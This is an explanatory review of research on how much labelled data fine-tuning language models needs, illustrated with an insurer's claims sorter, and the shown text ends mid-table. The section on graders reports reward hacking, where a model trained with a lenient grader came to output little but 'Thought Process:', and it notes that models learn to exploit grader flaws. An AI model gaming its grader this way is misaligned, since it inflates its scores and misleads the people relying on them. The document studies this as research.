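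The procedure starts with up to 2,500 unlabelled examples. The model answers them all, and the developer picks out the 10% on which it was least confident. An expert labels 32 of these. The developer computes a gradient for each, without updating the model, and compares every pair using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The median over all the pairs is the measure of agreement, and a straight-line formula converts it to an AUC:

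predicted AUC = 0.545 × agreement + 0.310

An agreement of 0.35 gives a predicted AUC of about 0.5. A predicted AUC of 0.8 requires an agreement of 0.9, which means nearly all the examples pull the weights in the same direction. Average agreement across the 30 tasks was 0.21 before fine-tuning and about 0.11 after training on 50 examples. This drop fits the idea that the model quickly learns what the examples have in common, so that what remains to be learned is more specific to individual examples.

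The predicted AUC then gives an approximate curve:

*f*(*n*) = *n*<sup>*p*</sup>, with *p* = (1 − AUC)/AUC

Here *f* is the share of the possible gain, and *n* is the number of examples placed on a logarithmic scale, log(examples)/log(5,000), rather than the raw count. One example is at 0, about 71 are at 0.5 and 5,000 are at 1.

Suppose the insurer wants 90% of the possible gain. If the AUC is 0.8, then *p* is 0.25, and *n* must be 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 0.656. That corresponds to 5,000<sup>0.656</sup>, or about 267 examples. If the AUC is 0.5, then *p* is 1, *n* must be 0.9, and the answer is 5,000<sup>0.9</sup>, or about 2,133 examples. (Treating *n* as a simple fraction of 5,000 would give about 3,280 and 4,500, which is badly wrong for the faster task.)

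The highest AUC of any task in the experiment was 0.77, which implies that the task would need about 400 examples to get 90% of the gain from fine-tuning. The median task, with an AUC of about 0.41, would need roughly 2,800, and the task with the lowest AUC would need about 4,200. So although 50 examples often bring a large improvement, getting most of the possible gain usually takes a few thousand.

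The 8.6% error that Je and Raffel report is an average error of 0.086 in AUC, not in the number of examples. If the true AUC is 0.5, an error of that size in either direction gives estimates from about 1,500 to 2,700 examples. If the true AUC is 0.8, the range is about 40 to 700.

The gradient method's error is also only about a third lower than that of a crude guess. Guessing that each task has the average AUC of the other 29 would have given an error of about 0.13, based on the published values. Three simpler predictors, including the model's confidence and gradient agreement on randomly chosen examples, did about as well as the guess, with errors between 0.124 and 0.133.

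Even a rough prediction of how many examples are needed can save work. When the target was 90%, labelling 5,000 examples at the outset wasted an average of 2,602 labels. Adding labels in steps wasted none but took five extra training runs. Starting from the predicted number and adding more if necessary wasted 701 labels and took one extra run. If an adjuster takes ten minutes to label each claim, starting from the prediction would save about 317 hours compared with labelling all 5,000 at the outset.

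The method worked fairly well on ten further tasks, with an error of 0.109. The correlation was weaker for two other models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, and each model needed its own conversion formula. Using the method with a new model therefore requires first fine-tuning that model on many tasks.

### Finding names in medical disclosures

Medical researchers have to declare who pays them, and their statements are dense and irregularly worded. In *Sample Size Considerations for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Named Entity Recognition*, Majdik, Graham and colleagues (2024) trained models to label the people and organisations in these statements. Without fine-tuning, one model labelled the author "Sunakawa Y" as an organisation and sometimes labelled companies such as Eli Lilly as people.

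Experts annotated 490 disclosure statements, of which 147 were set aside for testing. The researchers drew 2,500 overlapping training sets from the rest, each with up to 200 statements (about 1,000 sentences), and used them to fine-tune four models with between 125 million and 774 million weights. To find where extra data starts to help less, they fitted two connected straight lines to each model's results, choosing the meeting point that gave the best fit. The lines met at 439 sentences for the best model and 527 for the worst, or roughly 85 to 100 statements. They estimated that an expert could annotate about 450 sentences in 74 to 225 minutes.

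The best model, RoBERTa-Large, reached an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names found. GPT-2 Large, the biggest of the four models, never got above 0.72 with the same data. Choosing a suitable model therefore mattered more than doubling the number of sentences.

Any curve that rises quickly and then slowly has a hinge, the point where it bends. A hinge does not prove that the curve is flat afterwards, and this curve ends at about 1,000 sentences. The task was also unusually clear-cut. The two annotators agreed on 98.3% of name boundaries and, where the boundaries matched, on 99.6% of the labels. Adjusters rating the severity of an injury would probably disagree much more often. Majdik and colleagues warn that less familiar categories, such as genes or symptoms, may need more examples.

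Their survey of earlier work suggests that researchers usually give little thought to the size of a dataset. Of 93 papers with human-annotated training data, only three gave a reason for the number of examples, and all three cited an earlier paper that had used as many or fewer.

### Prompting and fine-tuning with the same examples

A company with 30 labelled claims can put them in the prompt or fine-tune on them. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) compared these two options and a combination of them on 23 reasoning and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The combined method puts a few solved examples before each training example, and also includes solved examples in the prompt when the fine-tuned model is used. The table shows average accuracy for three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model.

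| Model weights | Labelled examples | In-context learning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 30 | 37.2% | 27.3% | 55.3% |
| 2 billion | about 150 | 37.6% | 50.7% | 67.5% |
| 9 billion | 30 | 57.1% | 52.8% | 68.7% |
| 9 billion | about 150 | 56.6% | 69.7% | 78.7% |
| 27 billion | 30 | 64.6% | 62.6% | 72.3% |
| 27 billion | about 150 | 64.2% | 72.6% | 81.8% |

With 30 examples, in-context learning beat ordinary fine-tuning at every model size. With more examples, in-context learning stopped improving, while fine-tuning gained between 10 and 23 points. Combining the two methods gave the best results throughout. Bornschein and colleagues estimate that the combination needs between a third and a tenth as much data for the same accuracy, or can match a model three times larger.

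They also gave the examples to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial model, without fine-tuning it. With about 150 examples per task, it reached 76.6%, slightly less than the nine-billion-weight model reached with the combined method and 150 labels. This is consistent with one of OpenAI's reasons for fine-tuning, that a smaller, cheaper model can do well on a particular task.

The advantage varied by task. On 11 simpler language tasks with at most 100 examples each, the largest model scored 82.5% with in-context learning, 82.6% with fine-tuning and 86.4% with both combined. The methods differed most on an artificial puzzle in which the model receives a string of 20 zeros and ones and has to write "even" or "odd" for each digit. The largest Gemma model got less than 2% of the strings right with 300 examples in its prompt. It got them all right after fine-tuning on about 100 examples, and the combined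 method needed about 30. In translation, extra examples made little difference.

Most of these tests used prompts that contained only examples and no instructions, which probably makes prompting look weaker than it is in practice. In one test, Bornschein and colleagues swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" in the training data. Adding a sentence to the prompt that explained the swap raised accuracy considerably for both ordinary fine-tuning and the combined method. The sentence substituted for extra labels, as Le Scao and Rush's prompts did.

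Studies with few training examples can also understate how many labels they used. Fine-tuning requires choices such as how far to move the weights at each step and how many passes to make through the data. Bornschein and colleagues point out that researchers have often made these choices using a large extra set of labelled examples, which a company with only 30 examples wouldn't have. Their procedure avoids the extra set by testing the model on each new example before training on it.

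The insurer will still want labelled claims for a final test. If the sorter gets 94% of 200 test claims right, the margin of error is about 3.3 points either way, which is too wide to tell reliably whether a rival sorter that scores 97% is better. The insurer may well need more labelled claims to test the sorter than to train it.

### OpenAI's rules of thumb

OpenAI, whose fine-tuning service is now closing, told developers that it saw improvements with 50 to 100 examples. It advised them to rethink the task or the prompt before collecting more data if 50 good examples had no effect. That is a sensible way to avoid wasting money, but it would lead a developer to give up on the tasks in Je and Raffel's experiment where accuracy stays flat at first and improves sharply later.

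OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* predicts that developers who already have a working model will see a similar improvement each time they double the number of examples. It suggests training once on the full dataset and once on half of it, then using the difference in performance to estimate the gain from doubling the data again. This is a simpler version of the test that Hernandez and colleagues recommend, which uses 1% and 10% of the data.

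The doubling rule describes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is the curve for an AUC of 0.5. There are about 12 doublings between one example and 5,000, so each would add about 8% of the possible gain. But 20 of the 30 tasks had an AUC below 0.5, and for those the fitted curve gets steeper with more data. Someone who ran the halving test with 100 examples of the object-tracking puzzle would predict roughly half of the possible gain at 5,000 examples, while the fitted curve reaches all of it. Near the ceiling, the rule overestimates the gain instead. In Je and Raffel's experiment, median accuracy rose by 5.6 points between 500 and 1,000 examples but by only 1.4 between 2,500 and 5,000.

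OpenAI also advises developers to include their best instructions in every training example, especially with fewer than 100 examples, because a model without instructions has to learn everything from the examples. It generally prefers a small set of good examples to a large set of poor ones. It warns that disagreement among the people who label the data limits how well a model can perform. If they agree on only 70% of the passages to extract from a text, the model probably can't do better than 70%. An insurer whose adjusters disagree about which claims are "moderate" and which are "major" might gain more from defining those terms than from labelling another thousand claims.

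### Rare claims, changing claims and free text

All these experiments draw their test questions from much the same source as the training examples and report an average score. An average score is a poor measure of performance on rare cases. Suppose one claim in a thousand involves a particular kind of fraud. A random sample of 500 training claims has a 61% chance of containing none of these. If the model misses every such claim, its accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice on a data efficiency curve.

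Collecting 50 of these claims by random sampling would mean labelling about 50,000 files, which would take an adjuster more than 8,000 hours. An insurer with a large archive could instead search it for claims with an investigation record or court case, but a newcomer would have no archive to search. So a curve that levels off at 2,500 examples is good evidence that routine claims need no more data, but a bigger archive may still contain valuable examples of rare ones. OpenAI likewise expects more examples to help particularly with edge cases, though it gives no measurements.

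The experiments also treat the task as fixed. Majdik and colleagues, for example, took all their disclosure statements from 2018. None of these curves shows how quickly old labels become less useful as treatments and laws change. If the insurer had to replace 500 labels a year, an adjuster would spend about 83 hours on them. A company that receives corrections from its users every day might avoid most of this modest but recurring work.

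Finally, nearly all the tasks have one short correct answer. Je and Raffel included four in which the model writes its own answer, but these are question-answering tasks that a program can score by comparing words with a reference answer. A letter explaining to a claimant why the insurer refused to pay has no such reference. Two good letters may share few words, and a single false statement about the policy may be all that makes a letter bad.

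## Experiments on style and reasoning with a thousand examples or fewer

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a chatbot on only 1,000 examples, when other developers were using tens of thousands to millions. They tested it by showing people its answer and another model's answer to the same prompt and asking which was better, a common method when answers can't be checked against a reference. Later researchers tried to get similar results in mathematics, eventually with a single training problem.

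### Learning how to answer

Zhou and colleagues started with a LLaMA model that had 65 billion weights and had only been pretrained. They assembled 1,000 examples: 400 highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of fiction from a Reddit writing forum, 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks, and 200 they wrote themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

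Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other chatbots on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as that of Google's chatbot, Bard, in 58%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. The researchers checked 50 of LIMA's answers and found that 44 did what the prompt asked.

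"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested what it calls the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. The paper takes its results as strong support for the hypothesis, and two smaller experiments also fit it. In the first, increasing the data up to 16-fold did not improve a smaller LLaMA model's answers, as graded by ChatGPT, but filtering out poor examples did. In the second, adding just 30 sample conversations raised LIMA's share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%.

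But people can like an answer that is wrong. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school-level maths problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the prompt from the LIMA experiment, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. On questions that required combining several facts, however, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model.

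Raghavendra and colleagues also trained Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. Formatting mistakes barely fell after the first 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full 7,500 maths problems. Accuracy rose roughly as a power law in the number of examples. The split between formatting and reasoning mistakes is a little uncertain because they were classified by GPT-4o, the same model that had preferred the wrong maths answers, but the rise in accuracy doesn't depend on its judgement. An insurer could probably teach a model the layout and tone of a claim letter with 100 examples, but would need a separate test of whether the letters describe the policy correctly.

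Part of the disagreement is over what it means for a model to have an ability already. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition:

*C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub> | *θ*) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task *T*, given a model with weights *θ*

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of changes to the weights, and the size of all three can be measured in bits. Nobody can compute the minimum size, but any program that works gives an upper limit. For some tasks, the researchers achieved strong performance with programs of only 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photo.

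Their results also explain how both sides could be partly right. Models fresh from pretraining could do the tasks well, but they typically needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best performance, while models that had been through their developers' later training needed far shorter ones. A company that builds on a finished commercial model therefore benefits from examples the model's developer has already paid for.

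The measure doesn't count the work of finding the program. An insurer might study 100,000 claims before writing one page of instructions that works. A competitor could copy that page immediately if it obtained it, but might otherwise need a lot of claims too to rediscover it.

### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025, two groups reported large gains in reasoning after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, on about a thousand examples. Each example was a problem with a long solution in which the writer tries an approach, checks it and corrects mistakes.

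Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, gathered 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a solution to each. They removed faulty entries, which left 51,581, and chose 384 for the final set from sources they trusted. From the rest they removed every question that either of two Qwen models could answer, which left 24,496. They brought the set to 1,000 by repeatedly picking a subject at random and drawing a question from it, favouring questions with long solutions.

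They compared this selection with others from the same pool. AIME is an exam for strong high-school mathematicians, MATH-500 is a collection of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
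| 1,000 spread evenly across subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 chosen by the full method | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

The careful selection beat the random one by four problems on AIME 2024, which has only 30. On the other two tests, the difference was small enough to be chance. The full pool did about as well as the chosen 1,000, although the margin of error on AIME is wide enough to hide a 20-point gain. The solutions didn't all have to be right, since an automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the chosen 1,000 as correct.

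Some of the final performance came from controlling how long the model reasoned, which required no data. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers blocked it and added the word "Wait", which often led it to find its own mistake. This and similar controls raised the AIME score to 56.7%.

More data may still help. DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, trained a model of the same size on 800,000 solutions, and it scored 72.6% on AIME. Those solutions came from a different model, so quantity isn't the only possible reason for the higher score. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could do as well.

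In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 817 problems. They started with tens of millions and kept only those that strong reasoning models often failed to solve. They collected solutions from people and models, studied what the best ones had in common, and used rules and a language model to choose one for each problem. Training on the 817 problems and their solutions raised the model's AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1% and its MATH-500 score from 79.4% to 94.8%.

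The gain on AIME looks much larger than in *s1* partly because the starting score was lower. The same original model got 26.7% in *s1* and 16.5% in this paper, probably because Muennighoff and colleagues scored one answer per problem, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 answers sampled with some randomness.

Ye and colleagues also trained the model on two larger public datasets. With 114,000 solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 model, it scored 50.2% on AIME. With 100,000 from NuminaMath, it scored 6.5%, lower than before the training. The researchers attribute the drop to uncurated reasoning. So training on a large archive of poor explanations can make a model worse. An insurer's old files might be such an archive if adjusters recorded their decisions in a few hurried words.

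But a competitor may not need the elaborate selection. In a side experiment, Ye and colleagues took 500 problems from past AIME exams, had R1 write the solutions, and reached 51.5%. Both the problems and R1 were publicly available.

The foundation model mattered far more. Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size and design, scored only 10.0% on AIME after training on the same 817 examples. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer model's better pretraining, especially in mathematics and code. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise cites the *s1* result as evidence that reasoning ability is latent in the pretrained weights.

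Mathematics suits this approach because the internet contains so much of it. By the same reasoning, the approach is less likely to work for a task with a large transfer gap, such as applying an insurer's unwritten rules.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, went down to a single problem. It asks how fast the wind must blow to exert a certain pressure on a sail, and the answer key gives 12.8 miles per hour. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Each training step worked like this:

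1. The researchers filled a batch with 128 copies of the problem.
2. The model wrote eight solutions to each copy. It chose its words partly at random, so the 1,024 attempts differed.
3. A program gave each attempt a score of 1 if its final answer matched the key and 0 if it didn't.
4. The training algorithm compared each score with the others in its group of eight, and made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

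The algorithm, GRPO, weights each attempt by its advantage,

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean) / standard deviation

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

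Before training, the model answered 12.8 about 6% of the time, so roughly 40% of the groups would contain at least one success, enough to start learning. At the next step, the slightly changed model wrote 1,024 new attempts. The best result with this problem came after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million scored attempts. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning on one example would have shown the model the same solution every time.

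Training on the best single problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as training on a set of 1,209 problems. The model learned to solve its training problem within 100 steps, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Eventually its solutions to the training problem became multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, while its answers to test problems stayed readable and mostly right.

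Wang and colleagues had ranked the problems by first training on all 1,209, so they needed more than one example to find this one. The choice hardly mattered, though, because most of the problems they tried individually raised the score by around 30 points or more. The main exceptions were one whose listed answer was wrong and one that the model almost never solved.

They also changed the answer that the program accepted for the sail problem.

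| Training on the sail problem | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Accepting 12.8, the official answer | 74.8% |
| Accepting 12.7, which is more accurate | 73.4% |
| Accepting 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gave | 57.0% |
| Accepting 929725, an absurd answer | 64.4% |
| No scores, only encouragement to vary its output | 63.4% |

When the program accepted only 929725, almost every attempt scored zero, so the model could learn nothing from the scores. It still gained 28 points. The training also included a term that encourages varied output, and the last row shows that this term alone had about the same effect. So only about 10 of the 39 points gained came from the correct answer.

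The untrained model often failed to finish its answer in the required form, and sometimes repeated a meaningless word until it ran out of space. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the improvement came from fixing this, whether the model was trained on one problem or the full set. Training on the sail problem also brought some improvement that this fix doesn't explain.

### Random rewards and familiar test problems

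In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by scoring its attempts at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the scores were correct. Rewarding wrong answers raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and rewarding only the correct format raised it by 13.8.

One explanation involves GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a token's probability, which is often about 20%. A token with a probability of 1% can rise to only 1.2%, while a token at 90% has a limit of 108%, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random scores raise and lower probabilities equally often, but the limit blocks more of the increases for rare tokens. According to *Spurious Rewards*, this bias can strengthen whatever the model already tended to do.

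Qwen already tended to reason by writing computer code. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects article on the experiment, reports that the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90% under the uninformative rewards, and that accuracy rose too. Random rewards may therefore have made a useful habit more consistent without teaching the model any mathematics.

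In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

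Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Qwen improved steadily on these when trained with correct scores, did not improve reliably with random scores, and got worse with reversed scores. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen recall answers from pretraining. The experiment is strong evidence that MATH-500 gives inflated results for Qwen, but weaker evidence that memory is the whole explanation, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new.

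Later work gives other explanations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. It also argues that its training data was not in Qwen's pretraining, although Wu and colleagues are mainly concerned with the test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two versions of OLMo-2 the same attempts with the same random scores. One version had just finished the main stage of pretraining, and the other had trained on a further five billion tokens. The results still differed, so the difference must come partly from what each version had already learned.

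Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make the simpler objection that researchers who claim reinforcement learning has improved a model's reasoning should at least show that it scores higher than the original model does when prompted with a few examples, which requires no training. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the standard chat formatting had lowered the original Qwen model's score, and that much of the apparent gain disappeared when they tested that model without it.

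Wang and colleagues' results for other models and a newer exam, AIME 2025, show how much of the one-problem result holds up. Qwen couldn't complete any of the AIME 2025 problems when given the first 60% of the text, so memorization is unlikely to explain gains on that exam.

| Model and test | Before | 1 problem | 2 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of six tests | 22.4% | 40.2% | 41.3% | 42.8% |
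| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 10.8% | 12.1% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, average of six tests | 17.5% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AIME 2025 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Llama gains about as much from one problem as from 1,209, but only because neither helps much. For Qwen on the newer exam, the gain from one problem shrinks to about four points, while the full set gives nearly eight. That difference is about one exam question, so it could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a single problem is enough.

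The supervised results seem more reliable. LIMA's 1,000 examples worked on a LLaMA model, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that format improved quickly in other models too. Muennighoff and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both used Qwen, but their models also improved on science questions. Memorised answers to MATH-500 can't explain why Ye and colleagues' model rose from 27.3% to 75.4% on a 2024 Chinese mathematics competition, even though none of its training problems were in Chinese.

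### Graders as a form of data

OpenAI advised companies that used its reinforcement fine-tuning service to start with several dozen to a few hundred tasks, and to add more only if the method proved useful. The service accepted up to 50,000 tasks.

Its demonstration trains a model to answer questions about a fictional company's security, such as whether the company has a dedicated security team. The model must answer "yes", "no" or "needs review" and explain why. Half the score depends on whether the answer matches the recorded one, and the other half on GPT-4o's rating of the explanation from 0 to 1.

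The instructions to GPT-4o, the grader, contain the company's entire security policy, a description of what earns each mark, and sample answers with their scores. For example, the answer that the company follows GDPR, the European data protection law, earns only 0.75 because it doesn't mention that customers can get documents to prove it. Someone who knew what customers ask for had to decide that this omission mattered. The training file may contain only 100 questions, but the grader applies that person's judgement to every attempt at each question. Each question also comes with a recorded answer and explanation, which makes it a labelled example.

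According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, early customers used the method to assign medical billing codes, find passages that support a legal claim, analyse tax questions, enforce content rules and write code for chip design. OpenAI sells the method and chose these success stories, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. They suggest that the method suits tasks with answers that experts agree on and a program can check.

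OpenAI recommends graders whose scores rise gradually as answers improve. A grader for the claims sorter could give full marks for the right severity, half marks for a neighbouring category, and nothing for calling a catastrophic injury minor. An experienced adjuster could write it in perhaps an afternoon, and a competitor could hire an adjuster to do the same. The insurer could reuse the grader to fine-tune the next foundation model.

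Making a grader reliable is harder. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors in this kind of training. Programs that compare answers with a key tend to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Language models used as graders tend to accept too many answers. One gave high scores to answers that only began like careful reasoning. After a model was trained with this grader, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

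Random mistakes do much less damage. When researchers reversed the scores for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct scores, though Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the type of error matters more than the rate, and that the worst errors are the ones a model can learn to exploit. For example, if the claims grader favours any explanation that quotes the policy, the model will learn to quote the policy whether or not the passage is relevant, and its scores will keep rising.

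An insurer can catch such errors by comparing the grader's marks with the known outcomes of closed claims. If an injury that the grader accepted as minor later led to two operations and a lawsuit, the grader needs fixing. An established insurer has thousands of closed claims to check against, while a newcomer would have to buy them or wait years for its own to close.

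## Experiments where small datasets fall short

Most of the tasks so far drew on things the models had learned in pretraining, such as how a court opinion reads or how to solve an equation. An insurer's software may need facts that no pretraining text contained, such as that the insurer stopped paying for a certain back operation in March. It may also have to follow the company's own terminology in several languages, or recognise a kind of fraud that turns up once in a thousand claims. A few thousand examples are often too few to teach a model these things, and training on them can weaken abilities it already had.

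### New facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on sets of about 6,000 short questions, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. They first checked which answers the model already knew by asking each question 170 times, using ten prompts with different sample questions. They counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong.

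The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it could reproduce every training answer, but it had become worse at the test questions. When all the training facts were unknown, test accuracy fell from a peak of 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on the facts the model had known most reliably before training fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

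Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to these results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · *K* − 8.3 · *U*

Here *K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, as shares of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower the score by about four points. For such a set, the measured score fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Learning where unfamiliar places are also led to more mistakes on other kinds of question, such as who founded what. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites studies that found the same harm in long answers and in general instruction data.

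Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoids most of the harm, but the model doesn't learn the new facts the insurer may have wanted to teach it. Another option is to replace the unknown answers with "I don't know". A model trained this way declined to answer over 40% of the test questions and got 61.8% of the rest right, even after long training.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, mainly on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights. The model learned about 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on other facts it had known fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When they left out the unknown facts, that accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the new facts caused the drop, rather than fine-tuning itself.

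They then trained the model on invented facts to find out why. After learning that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. New facts seem to interfere with stored facts about things with similar names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a related effect, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. An insurer would mostly want to teach a model about hospitals, treatments and policies with ordinary names, so the new facts would probably interfere with what the model already knows.

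The 95% figure is also generous, because Kaplan and colleagues tested the new facts with the same questions they used in training. A claims model would have to apply a rule about back operations to a file that never mentions the rule.

Teaching a model facts also takes repetition. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of information they had stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, mostly in varied wording, the models stored about two bits per weight. When each appeared 100 times, they stored about one. At two bits per weight, a model with seven billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which is more than the content of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits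 per weight.

So the model has more than enough capacity to store an insurer's handling manual, but the manual may state each rule only once. The model would probably need fewer than 1,000 repetitions to learn the rules, because Allen-Zhu and Li were filling their models to capacity, and Gekhman and colleagues' pretrained model could repeat every answer after 50 repetitions.

### Rewriting a small archive

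Another model can write the repetitions. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) started with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens, as much text as 650 claim files of 2,000 tokens each. They wanted Llama 3 8B to answer 4,609 multiple-choice questions about these texts without having the texts in front of it. Before any training on them, it got 39.49% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

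Continued pretraining on the original texts made the model worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on such a narrow set of texts harmed the model's general English, and that it learned little from seeing each fact in only one form. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B.

They then had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text and write passages about how pairs and triples of them are related. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the original amount, and continued pretraining on this text raised accuracy to 56.22%. Each doubling of the generated text added roughly the same number of points. Plain paraphrases helped less, and the researchers stopped making them at 38 million tokens.

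The rewritten passages contain no new information, so Yang and colleagues built a mathematical model of why they help. It treats knowledge as a network of things joined by relations. If one file links a surgeon to a clinic and another links the clinic to inflated bills, a passage about the surgeon and the bills can state the connection outright. After *t* passages, the share of relations the model knows is approximately

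*p* + *C* · (1 − Σ μ<sub>k</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>k</sub>)<sup>*t*</sup>)

where *p* is the share that the source states directly and *C* is roughly the share that someone could work out by chaining stated relations together. The sum covers groups of relations. Group *k* makes up a fraction μ<sub>k</sub> of the total, and each new passage has a probability *a*<sub>k</sub> of supplying any one relation in it. The easy relations come first, which is why progress slows, and accuracy can't rise above *p* + *C*. An insurer could therefore multiply its archive with computing power, but rewriting can't supply a fact that the archive doesn't contain or imply.

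A better training method can reduce the need to paraphrase training documents. *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts parts of the input text during training. On questions about companies, a model trained this way on the original documents scored 26.84, while a model trained the ordinary way on nine times as much paraphrased text scored 22.35.

### Where retrieval does better

Yang and colleagues got a better result from retrieval than from the rewriting. With retrieved passages in its prompt, the Llama model answered 60.35% of the questions correctly without the extra training. Retrieval needs a fact to be written down only once, and it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model forgets nothing. Combining retrieval with the trained model raised accuracy slightly, to 62.60%.

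The retrieval software found a passage from the right article for 99.63% of the questions, so few of the remaining mistakes came from retrieving the wrong article. GPT-4 got 86.09% right, but it had the whole article in its prompt, whereas the passages Llama received may have left out the relevant page. Still, switching to a model with better reading comprehension would probably have helped far more than the 455 million tokens did.

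More recent training methods can beat retrieval. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined rewritten documents with generated questions and explained answers, using up to 700 million tokens. They also had the rewriting model focus on a particular question each time, which made the text more varied. The table compares the results for two models with about eight billion weights.

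| Documents and model | Retrieval only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
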